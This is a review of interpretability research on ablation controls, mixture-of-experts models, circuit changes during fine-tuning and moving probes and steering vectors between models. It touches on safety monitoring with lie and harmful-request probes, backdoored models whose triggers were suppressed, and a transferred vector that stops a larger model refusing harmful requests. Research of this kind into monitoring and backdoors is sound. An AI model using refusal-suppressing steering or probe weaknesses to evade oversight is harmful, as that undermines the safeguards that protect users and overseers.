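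### A circuit or general damage

In each of the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important heads for the names and for the facts belong to the same group in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer builds on the output of layer 0, so removing half of that layer's query heads, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, or a quarter, as in Qwen2.5-7B, might damage the model's processing of almost any text. The model would then fail at both tasks even if the heads were not a circuit for either.

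To check whether the ablation had simply caused general damage, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle of the model instead. This did no damage, but a middle layer is a weak control for the first layer. The models' answers on the Mary and John task give mixed evidence. Venkatesh measured how strongly each model preferred the right name to the wrong one. After the ablation, Qwen2.5-1.5B clearly preferred the wrong name, which suggests that the heads had been doing something specific, although a damaged model might also favor "John" because it appears twice. Qwen2.5-7B had almost no preference, as one would expect from general damage.

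*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) demonstrates a better control. In a model with 16 heads in layer 0, removing four chosen heads cut accuracy on the task of interest from 84% to 15%. The model's loss on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 1.71 to 1.82. Removing four other heads from the same layer left task accuracy unchanged. Removing all 16 reduced task accuracy to 13% but also raised the loss to 3.96, so the model had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Task accuracy alone would barely have distinguished removing the four chosen heads from removing all 16.

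Many circuits would fail this kind of check. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found circuits for six tasks, including addition and the names task, then removed each circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. With the main circuit-finding method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were multilayer perceptrons. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more task-specific, with a difference of 29.4 points. However, they varied between examples of the same task.

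This problem can arise in any architecture, but grouped-query attention makes it more likely when researchers ablate whole key-value heads, because each ablation removes more of the model. They can reduce the risk by ablating single query heads, using controls from the same layer, and measuring the loss on ordinary text.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

Kimi K3 and many other large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the multilayer perceptron in a layer with many smaller networks called experts. A component called the router gives each expert a score for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

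y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the selected experts

where x is the activation, E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is the weight that the router gives it. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model popular with researchers, selects 8 of 64 experts in each layer.

Researchers can still train probes and sparse autoencoders on the activations between layers of a mixture-of-experts model. But ablating an expert has no direct effect on tokens that the router sends elsewhere, so an ablation test has to include tokens routed to that expert. The router is also a new component, and researchers have to explain why it selects one expert instead of another.

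Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that mixture-of-experts models are easier to interpret than standard models. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts in 12 models, with each probe using between 1 and 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept, while standard models tended to spread a concept over several neurons. The advantage was greater when the router selected a smaller share of the experts. It also held when they compared OLMoE-1B-7B with a standard model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters for each token.

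Part of this advantage may come from how Herbst and colleagues chose the probes. They reported the best result across all layers of a standard model, and across all layers and all experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The second search has many more candidates, so it is more likely to find a good neuron by chance. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and those tokens may be easier to classify.

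Herbst and colleagues then used a language model to describe what each expert does. They showed it 20 passages in which the expert had an especially large effect on the activations, and it wrote a one-sentence label, such as one about closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. A second language model received the label and 20 new passages, half from the expert and half from other experts in the same layer, and decided which passages fit the label. For most experts, the score was above 0.8.

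The score is called F1 and combines two measures:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of passages marked as fitting that really came from the expert, and R is the share of the expert's passages that the language model found. A perfect score is 1.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports much lower scores on a stricter test. The paper aims to explain every case in which the router selects an expert, not just those in which the expert has the most influence. Only 15% of the test passages came from the expert, and the language model could not accept a passage just because it contained similar words. The paper's own method finds the sparse autoencoder features that best predict the router's choice, and a language model then summarizes them. This method scored 0.60 on OLMoE-1B-7B and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

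Lasy and colleagues point out that the two sets of scores are not comparable. Someone who marked every passage as fitting would have a recall of 1 in both tests. Their precision would be 0.5 and their F1 0.67 in the test with equal numbers, but 0.15 and 0.26 in the stricter test. An F1 of 0.60 in the stricter test is therefore further above this baseline than 0.8 is in the test with equal numbers.

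| Method | Test | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "fits" | Equal numbers | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Herbst and colleagues | Equal numbers | above 0.8 for most experts | not tested |
| Always answering "fits" | 15 in 100 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Herbst and colleagues | 15 in 100 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Lasy and colleagues | 15 in 100 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Both papers include OLMoE-1B-7B, so comparing their results on it shows how much the test matters. The earlier method scored 0.31 on this model in Lasy and colleagues' own test, barely above the baseline. The labels for 19% of the experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

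The papers also disagree about what experts do. Herbst and colleagues describe them as specialists in narrow tasks, while Lasy and colleagues found that an expert typically handles many unrelated things. They took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorted the features from all the experts into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one cluster if it had a single specialty, and into about 17 if they were chosen at random. The average was about 11. One expert handled both programming instructions in C and text about herbs and spices.

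Both descriptions could be right, because one covers the passages where an expert matters most and the other covers everything the router sends to it. This difference matters for safety. If a developer labels an expert "toxic chemicals" based on its strongest passages and disables it, the model might lose unrelated abilities, and other experts might still supply the dangerous knowledge. Either could happen even if the label scored 0.9 on the easier test.

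Neither team explained experts in models close to the size of Kimi K3. Herbst and colleagues labeled experts in models with up to 30 billion parameters, about 1% of Kimi K3's total. They expect their findings to hold in larger models that select a similarly small share of experts, but they lacked the computing power to check.

### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

Training can also change a model's internal workings without changing its architecture. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use post-training to make it more useful. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on examples of good answers. If a stronger model wrote the answers, this is a form of distillation.

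Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits through the supervised fine-tuning of two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used activation patching to measure how much each connection between components influenced the output. They then calculated how far the circuit had moved:

distance = Σ |influence before − influence after|, summed over all connections

Fine-tuning changed circuits substantially, even for tasks that a model could already do. Accuracy at choosing the right pronoun for a name was above 85% before fine-tuning, yet many of the important components changed. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving multilayer perceptrons, so circuits for recalling facts, which rely more on perceptrons, changed less than circuits for skills such as induction.

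Measurement error may explain some of this movement, but it is probably not the main explanation. When Chen and colleagues searched for the same circuit twice, using different samples of the data, the two results agreed less on the attention connections than on the perceptron connections. The attention connections might therefore have seemed to move more even if nothing had changed. On the names task, however, a much larger dataset raised the agreement for attention from 0.55 to 0.70 but reduced the distance by only about 5%.

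The distance also does not show whether the circuit worked in a new way. Tigges and colleagues found that different heads could take over a step of a circuit while the steps stayed the same, and such a change would count as movement here. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes an earlier study in which fine-tuning kept the same components in the same roles and strengthened them. That study traced how a model keeps track of which object has which property, so the difference between the two findings may depend on the task.

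Chen and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found before fine-tuning is useful for guiding it. Some researchers use circuits to choose which parts of a model to train, hoping to improve one skill without damaging others. For an arithmetic task, the team trained only the 800 components ranked most important in the circuit. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 components chosen at random. Choosing components from a circuit found after an ordinary round of fine-tuning gave considerably better results. In this test, the method identified useful components only when it was applied to a model that had already been fine-tuned.

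This result concerns guidance for training, but its practical consequence applies to monitoring too. A developer that relies on particular attention heads to detect or prevent a behavior needs to identify the relevant heads again after each round of fine-tuning, because a good score on the task is no evidence that the old heads still matter.

### Steering vectors and probes after post-training

Some tools fitted to a model can remain useful after its circuits move. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors work on related models. They left the model's own parameters unchanged and used reinforcement learning, rather than subtracting one average activation from another, to find vectors that improved its answers to mathematics problems when added at every layer. They then added the vectors to other versions of the same model, such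 as one tuned to follow instructions or one specialized in mathematics.

They reported each result as

relative gain = (score with the other model's vectors − score without vectors) / (score with its own vectors − score without vectors)

A value of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the model's own, 0 means they have no effect, and a negative value means they do harm.

| Model that receives the vectors | Vectors from base model | Vectors from instruction-tuned model | Vectors from mathematics model |
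|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.00 | 0.28 | none available |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 1.00 | none available |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

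In the Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters, vectors from the instruction-tuned and mathematics versions produced about a third of the gain that the base model's own vectors did. For example, if the base model solved 20% of the problems without vectors and 40% with its own, a relative gain of 0.38 would mean that it solved about 28% with vectors from another version.

For the larger Qwen2.5 model, vectors from the mathematics version kept 74% of their effect in the base model but made the instruction-tuned model worse. In all three families, vectors transferred better from the base model to the instruction-tuned one than the other way around. Sinii and colleagues see the gains as evidence that post-training largely preserves the relevant directions. That is a reasonable reading of most of the results, but a developer could not have predicted from the other results which combination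 would do harm.

The shared effect may also be simpler than a shared way of reasoning. Sinii and colleagues separately trained a vector for only the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without steering, produced about three-quarters of the vector's improvement. In a Llama model, the corresponding word was "Step". The vectors in the table acted on every layer, so a better opening word can't explain all of their effect. But two models could both benefit from a better opening word without solving problems in the same way.

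Probes have been more reliable in the one comparison that covers both instruction tuning and distillation. Tsatsos trained probes to recognize harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to an instruction-tuned and a distilled version of each. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees during post-training, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the main test and 0.053 on a second test.

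A probe can still work after this much rotation because part of the original separation is enough. If the direction turns by 30 degrees and nothing else changes, the two groups stay about 87% (cos 30°) as far apart along the probe's old direction. Tsatsos found that the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation in the distilled models, slightly more than rotation alone would leave.

A reused probe also keeps its faults. On the second test, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. The result also may not apply to all tools or models. Tsatsos describes an earlier test in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model were reused on its chat version. For Mistral-7B, the reused autoencoder worked almost as well as one trained on the chat version, but the same approach worked poorly for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. When direct reuse fails, researchers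 can try to fit a map from one model's activations to the other's.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers now train many models to reason step by step, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. This training seems to change a model's internal workings less than distillation does. When Tsatsos compared activations before and after training, the cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96 for distilled models, but at least 0.9998 for the available models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Tsatsos left these models out of the main experiment because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a larger change.

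*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the changes in more detail, using a single sparse autoencoder per layer for the base model and every later checkpoint. Sparse autoencoders can learn different features each time they are trained, so using a separate one for each checkpoint might have shown differences that were not in the model. During training on mathematics, the features changed slightly and gradually. Most of the change was in a few late-layer features related to the format of the answer rather than the content of the problem. Strengthening these features in the base model produced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning without any of the training.

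Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly helps models use abilities they already have. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but reduced the range of problems they could solve in up to 256 attempts. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. Training neither added nor removed information about the seven concepts tested, but it changed which features were most prominent in the middle layers.

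*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared how different kinds of training affect attention heads. Distillation and supervised fine-tuning added many heads to the circuits for mathematics problems, and most of them stayed active. Reinforcement learning activated fewer heads, and these came and went as the model's reward rose and fell. A circuit found at one point in training might therefore be out of date a few hundred steps later.

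The importance of the new heads is less clear. Park and colleagues removed 5 to 10 of them from two distilled models and tested the models on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The smaller model's score fell from 30% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem, while the larger model's score rose from 40% to 53.3%. Removing heads linked to trivia questions reduced the smaller model's scores to zero on all four tests, which looks like general damage. The team also used different texts to find the circuits before and after training, because each model had its own style of answer, so some heads may have seemed new only because the text had changed.

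If reinforcement learning changes so little, a probe or steering vector from before training has a good chance of still working afterwards. But *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* cites a finding that reinforcement learning barely changes a model's predictions at most tokens and changes them greatly at a few. If one of those few tokens is where a model decides whether to cheat on a task, the average similarity would not reveal the change.

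These experiments also used far less reinforcement learning than frontier developers do. Most used small models and a single subject, usually mathematics, where the reward depends on a correct answer. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3.1 Pro across hundreds of fields of work, and nobody outside the company knows how much that training changed its activations. The company could measure this by running the same texts through checkpoints before and after the training, and by testing the old probes on new cases with known answers.

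## Moving a probe or steering vector between models

The probes and steering vectors in the previous section moved between versions of one model, whose activations all had the same length. Models of different sizes usually have activations of different lengths, for example 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. Even if the lengths matched, the tenth number in one model would have no particular relation to the tenth number in another. Researchers therefore convert the probe or vector first, using a map they learn from texts both models have processed.

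Fitting the map requires no labels. Suppose a researcher has thousands of labeled lies from a small model and none from a large one. She could train a lie detector on the small model, fit the map on ordinary web pages and use it to transfer the detector to the large model. She would still need labeled lies from the large model to measure how well the detector works there.

### Two transfer rules

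Let h_A be the source model's activation for a text and h_B the target model's activation for the same text. An affine map estimates one from the other by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a fixed offset:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Researchers choose M and b to keep the error small over thousands of texts. They also fit a map in the opposite direction:

h_A ≈ R h_B + c

When the two models' activations differ in length, R can't be an exact inverse of M, so researchers have to fit it too.

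Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, derive a separate rule for each kind of tool. A steering vector v is a change to an activation. If the source activation moves from h_A to h_A + v, the mapped activation moves by

[M(h_A + v) + b] − [M h_A + b] = M v

The offset cancels, so the vector to add in the target model is Mv.

A probe with weights w gives the source activation the weighted sum wᵀh_A as its score. Someone who has only the target's activation can estimate the source's activation with the reverse map and apply the probe to that:

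wᵀh_A ≈ wᵀ(R h_B + c) = (Rᵀw)ᵀ h_B + wᵀc

The probe's weights in the target model are therefore Rᵀw, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped. The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks texts. But a developer who raises an alarm above a certain score would have to adjust that threshold.

For a small example, suppose each activation contains two numbers. The target's first number is always twice the source's first number plus 10, and its second number is the sum of the source's two numbers. Then

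M = [2 0; 1 1], b = (10, 0), R = [0.5 0; −0.5 1], c = (−5, 5)

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. Suppose also that the source's second number registers whether a statement is false, so that (0, 1) serves as both the probe and the steering vector. The steering rule gives M(0, 1) = (0, 1), while the probe rule gives Rᵀ(0, 1) = (−0.5, 1). The same direction in the source model has become two different directions in the target.

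| | Source activation | Source score | Target activation | Score with probe rule | Score with steering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | (4, 3) | 3 | (18, 7) | −2 | 7 |
| Text 2 | (0, 6) | 6 | (10, 6) | 1 | 6 |

The probe rule gives both texts scores 5 lower than in the source model, so the second text still ranks higher, but the steering rule reverses the order. Using the probe rule to move a steering vector is also a mistake. Adding the resulting vector, (−0.5, 1), to the target's activation for the first text is equivalent to moving the source's activation from (4, 3) to (3.75, 4.25), which changes a number that has nothing to do with falsehood. The two rules agree if the map only rotates activations, because a rotation's inverse is its transpose.

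In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) depart from the steering rule by adding the offset to the carried vector. In the example, this would give (10, 1), which mostly changes the wrong number. Their experiments still worked, perhaps because the offset was small compared with the carried vectors.

### From smaller to larger models in one family

Bello and colleagues propose that an affine map can connect any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They reason that such models learn many of the same features but store them in different coordinates. They tested this by transferring steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B.

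One vector, transferred from a smaller model, was meant to stop the larger model from refusing harmful requests. Based on GPT-4.1's ratings of the responses, it had about the same effect as a vector made in the larger model, but this test averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength. On a larger set of multiple-choice tasks, transferred vectors and those made in the larger model also changed the model's preferences in similar ways for most tasks. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could be used to steer one with 70 billion, and they mention a concurrent study that found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

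*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested the maps more directly. In model stitching, a text passes through the early layers of one model, a map converts the activations, and the later layers of another model predict the next token. With a perfect map, the predictions would be as good as the second model's own.

| Stitched pair | Smaller model's loss | Larger model's loss | Loss when stitched from smaller to larger |
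|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million to 160 million | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion to 9 billion | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The stitched GPT-2 predicted about as well as the smaller model, but the stitched Pythia and Gemma models did worse than either of the models they combined. Chen and colleagues see these results as evidence that the models share many features. That interpretation is fair, since a poor map would have produced nonsense, but the maps also lost information that the larger models' later layers needed.

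Some of this loss is unavoidable. A map from 2,304 numbers to 3,584 can reach at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions, which leaves at least 1,280 out of reach. If the larger model uses those dimensions to represent something the smaller one doesn't, a probe or steering vector moved from the smaller model can't target it. This limitation matters for safety work because the problems that worry researchers most may appear only in more capable models.

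Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe transferred from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one did about as well as a probe trained on the larger model. Chen and colleagues also transferred probes that used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. These did poorly at recognizing programming languages and human languages until the team retrained them.

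The sparse autoencoders themselves did not transfer well enough to use directly. In the Gemma pair, the original autoencoder left 21% of the variation in the smaller model's activations unexplained, while the transferred version left 42% unexplained in the larger model. But in the Pythia pair, starting training from a transferred autoencoder reduced the computation needed to reach a high-quality one by 30% to 50%.

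Chen and colleagues made steering vectors that switch Gemma's responses from English to one of 20 other languages. They then compared vectors made in the 9-billion-parameter model with vectors transferred from the 2-billion-parameter model.

| Language | Responses in that language, native vector | Responses in that language, carried vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
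| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

A researcher who had tested only German and Spanish might have expected Greek to work too. Carried vectors tended to work better for languages common in web text, possibly because the data used to fit the map contained more of them. For French and Italian, the carried vector did far better than the native one, so the native vector is not always a good measure of what steering can achieve. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for languages.

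### Between families

The Gemma and Pythia experiments each stayed within one model family. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. These models are similar in size, so the experiment tests transfer between families, not from small models to large ones.

They first asked whether the best direction for a probe is also the best for steering. They calculated directions from the formula

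w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts, such as true and false answers, Σ measures how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. If λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. If λ is very large, it gives the simple difference between averages that Nguyen and colleagues used for their evaluation-awareness probe.

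Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in each model. They compared steering directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the simple difference than the best direction for probing. For truthfulness, the direction that probed well had only 21% to 64% of the simple difference's steering effect. In Gemma, the simple difference steered truthfulness successfully but had an AUROC of only 0.596 as a probe. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence that a direction will steer well, and vice versa.

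The Gemma result may also help explain why Manek's evaluation-awareness probes did poorly on some Gemma models, since they relied on the same subtraction. But Manek studied an older generation of Gemma and a different concept.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps to carry directions between models, using 12,800 ordinary texts unrelated to truthfulness or sentiment. They tested these two concepts on six combinations of source and target model, for 12 transfers in total. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's above-chance performance. For example, if a native probe had an AUROC of 0.96, where chance is 0.5, a carried probe that kept 85% would have an AUROC of about 0.89. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of the 12 transfers.

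The gap between probing and steering is less certain than these figures suggest. The native probes had nearly perfect AUROCs, and near the top of that scale, a large loss of separation between the two groups barely changes the score. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation itself, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of it and beat steering in nine of the 12 transfers. By the criteria they had set in advance, nine of the 12 transfers were inconclusive. The transfers also share the same three models, so one unusual model can affect many of them.

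The choice of transfer rule had a much clearer effect. Probes moved into Gemma with the correct rule kept 86% to 91% of their above-chance performance. With the steering rule, they kept between −10% and 17%, which is close to chance. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma kept 62% to 81% of the native effect with the correct rule and almost none with the probe rule. Someone who used the wrong rule could easily mistake the conversion error for a difference in how the models represent truthfulness.

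A map that works on ordinary text may fit less well on the texts that matter for a probe or steering vector. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on new ordinary texts, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A developer moving a lie detector between models would want to measure the map's fit on conversations like those the detector is meant to monitor.

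### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) makes the largest jump in size, moving a steering vector from Qwen3-1.7B to models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. Vitenko obtained the vector by training a natural language autoencoder on the smallest model and editing the autoencoder's explanations.

Reasoning models often stop to check their work with a phrase such as "Wait". Vitenko found 35 places in one solution to a mathematics problem where the model was about to do this. The verbalizer, the half of the autoencoder that turns activations into text, described the activation at each place. The last paragraph of each description predicts what comes next, and Vitenko replaced it with a prediction that the solution would simply continue. The other half of the autoencoder turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The steering vector was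 the average difference between each pair of activations, and adding it at paragraph breaks made the model check its work less.

Vitenko then fitted a map to each larger model, multiplied the vector by the map's matrix and tuned the steering strength on separate problems. The vector shortened solutions at every model size.

| Qwen3 model | Steering strength | Tokens saved on 400 MATH problems | Change in accuracy on these problems | Change in accuracy on competition problems |
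|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| 8 billion | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 points | −3.2 points |
| 30 billion | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 points | −5.4 points |
| 235 billion | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 points | −5.6 points |

Random vectors carried through the same maps made solutions longer, so the maps alone did not cause the savings. In the two middle models, the carried vector saved more than a vector made in those models by subtracting average activations, which saved about 26%. The carried vector also kept its main fault. At every model size, it lowered accuracy on hard problems, where some checks are probably necessary.

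The best steering strength did not transfer between models. It was twice as high for the largest model as for the two mid-sized ones, and at a strength of 2 the largest model hit the length limit in 39% of its solutions. Vitenko could find a safe strength only by testing each target model on problems with known answers.

This is good evidence that a simple direction can still work in a model 138 times as large from the same family. But shorter reasoning is easy to produce without a vector. On the full GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, asking the smallest model to be concise reduced its token use by 35%, compared with 46% for the vector. All the tests used mathematics problems and Qwen3 models, so they provide little evidence about whether a vector for honesty would work across the same increase in size, or whether any vector would work in another developer's model.

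Vitenko also tested whether the small model's verbalizer could read the larger models. This is a harder task than steering, because the map has to preserve much more of each activation than a single direction. A reverse map converted the larger model's activation, the verbalizer described it, and the rest of the autoencoder rebuilt it from the description. Vitenko scored the result by

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖û − u‖² / Σ‖u − ū‖²

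where u is the true activation scaled to length 1, û is the rebuilt activation scaled in the same way, and ū is the average of the true ones. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always giving the average would score 0.

| What the activation passed through | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Maps only | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| Maps and the small model's autoencoder | 0.334 | 0.386 |

The autoencoder scored 0.632 on its own model. Most of the loss in the larger models came from turning activations into text and back, not from the maps. On passages of reasoning, the autoencoder scored only 0.304 even on its own model, so part of the problem is that it was trained on web pages and chats.

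A reconstruction score doesn't show whether the descriptions are about the larger model or only about the text it is processing. Vitenko therefore looked at places where the small and large models had processed the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. If the descriptions reflected the larger model, they should differ between the two activations in the same way. They did, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.07 to 0.19. Measuring the mapped activations without turning them into text gave a higher correlation of 0.38 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.17 for the 30-billion one.

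A borrowed verbalizer could therefore describe a conversation plausibly but miss what is distinctive about the model taking part in it, which would make it a poor tool for finding hidden intentions. Vitenko did not try reading the 235-billion-parameter model.

### What similar activations prove

These maps may work because models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. If this were true, high similarity between two models might seem to justify applying findings about one to the other.

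Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested how much such similarity means. They studied 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Their main measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X holds one model's activations, with a row for each problem, and Y holds the other model's activations for the same problems. Both have the average activation subtracted from every row. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. If each activation were a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two models' activations, so a correlation of 0.5 would give a CKA of 0.25. With longer activations, CKA measures whether problems with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in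 the other. Rotating or uniformly scaling a model's activations doesn't change CKA.

Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Among the 14 models in their main comparison, the average similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models process input in similar ways but produce answers differently, and that findings about early layers should transfer between models more easily than findings about later reasoning.

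However, untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models in the same comparison. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared design and the identical input. The score of 0.875 in the early layers may therefore reflect little that the models have learned, which makes it weak support for carrying over findings about how they process text. The low score for later layers is also uncertain, because Usama and Chang report a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis and don't reconcile the two results.

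Similar activations didn't mean similar answers either. The similarity between pairs of models' activations was 0.951 on problems where they gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. In every subject except mathematics, activations were also more similar on problems that most models got wrong than on problems that most got right, although the difference was negligible for common sense.

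Usama and Chang then asked whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answer would be correct, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of the models' answers in one test and 5.5% in another. The first test was especially limited because only five problems had been solved by every model.

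They interpret this as evidence that models share information about correctness without using it much. But the probe had found so little of this information that removing the probe's directions may have left most of the information in place. The safer conclusion is that a probe's success on two models doesn't show that either model relies on what the probe detects.

A similarity score also combines everything the models represent into one number. The map between the two Gemma models transferred a steering vector for German almost perfectly but barely transferred one for Greek. No single score for the pair could have predicted which vector would transfer.

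## The argument that small models can stand in for large ones

If a small model were a reliable guide to a large one, outside researchers could study frontier systems without access to them. In *Position* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, who all work at the AI company Martian, propose a law requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also release an "analog", an open model with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The company would distill the analog from the large model and give it the same training data and a closely matching architecture. An analog of a model the size of Kimi K3 would have 14 to 140 billion parameters. They estimate that the computing for an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

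The proposal depends on whether results from the analog also hold for the frontier model. Upadhyay and colleagues begin with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models' activations become more alike as the models grow. If so, an intervention found in a small model should have a counterpart in a large one. They add that capabilities improve smoothly with size, and infer that the effects of interventions will be predictable too. They also argue that larger models have more room to give each feature its own direction, and that these directions remain stable across sizes.

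### The evidence for transfer

Their best evidence comes from two experiments with steering vectors. In one, led by their co-author Narmeen Oozeer, researchers worked with models that had a backdoor, a trained behavior that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The researchers found a steering vector that suppressed the backdoor in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, then used a learned map to transfer it to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the trigger had worked almost every time in the larger models, but worked less than 5% of the time with the transferred vector. Vectors made directly in the larger models did about equally well.

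In the other experiment, Andrew Lee and colleagues transferred seven steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. At each strength, the transferred vectors had much the same effect as vectors made in the larger model. Each experiment cost less than $80 in computing.

The target models in these experiments were at most eight times as large as the source models, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. Vitenko's later experiment is closer to the proposal, because its largest target had about 140 times as many parameters as the source model. The source model's vector still worked on the larger model once Vitenko tuned its strength there.

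All these experiments transferred a direction for changing a behavior that both models had. A safety researcher might want to conclude something different, for example that a frontier model has no hidden backdoor because its analog has none. Successful steering is little evidence for that, since the large model could have learned something the analog did not.

### Whether models converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is also less secure than the argument requires. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity scores can rise with model size even when two sets of activations are unrelated. For scores such as CKA, the value expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in each activation and n is the number of inputs. Greater depth also makes a high score by chance more likely,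 because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs of layers, while two 80-layer models offer 6,400.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer matched the other model's inputs. They used the resulting scores to set a threshold τ that unrelated activations would rarely exceed, and rescaled the original score s:

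calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. After this correction, the rise in overall similarity with model size largely disappeared. Larger models still matched one another more closely in which inputs were nearest neighbors, but not in the distances between inputs.

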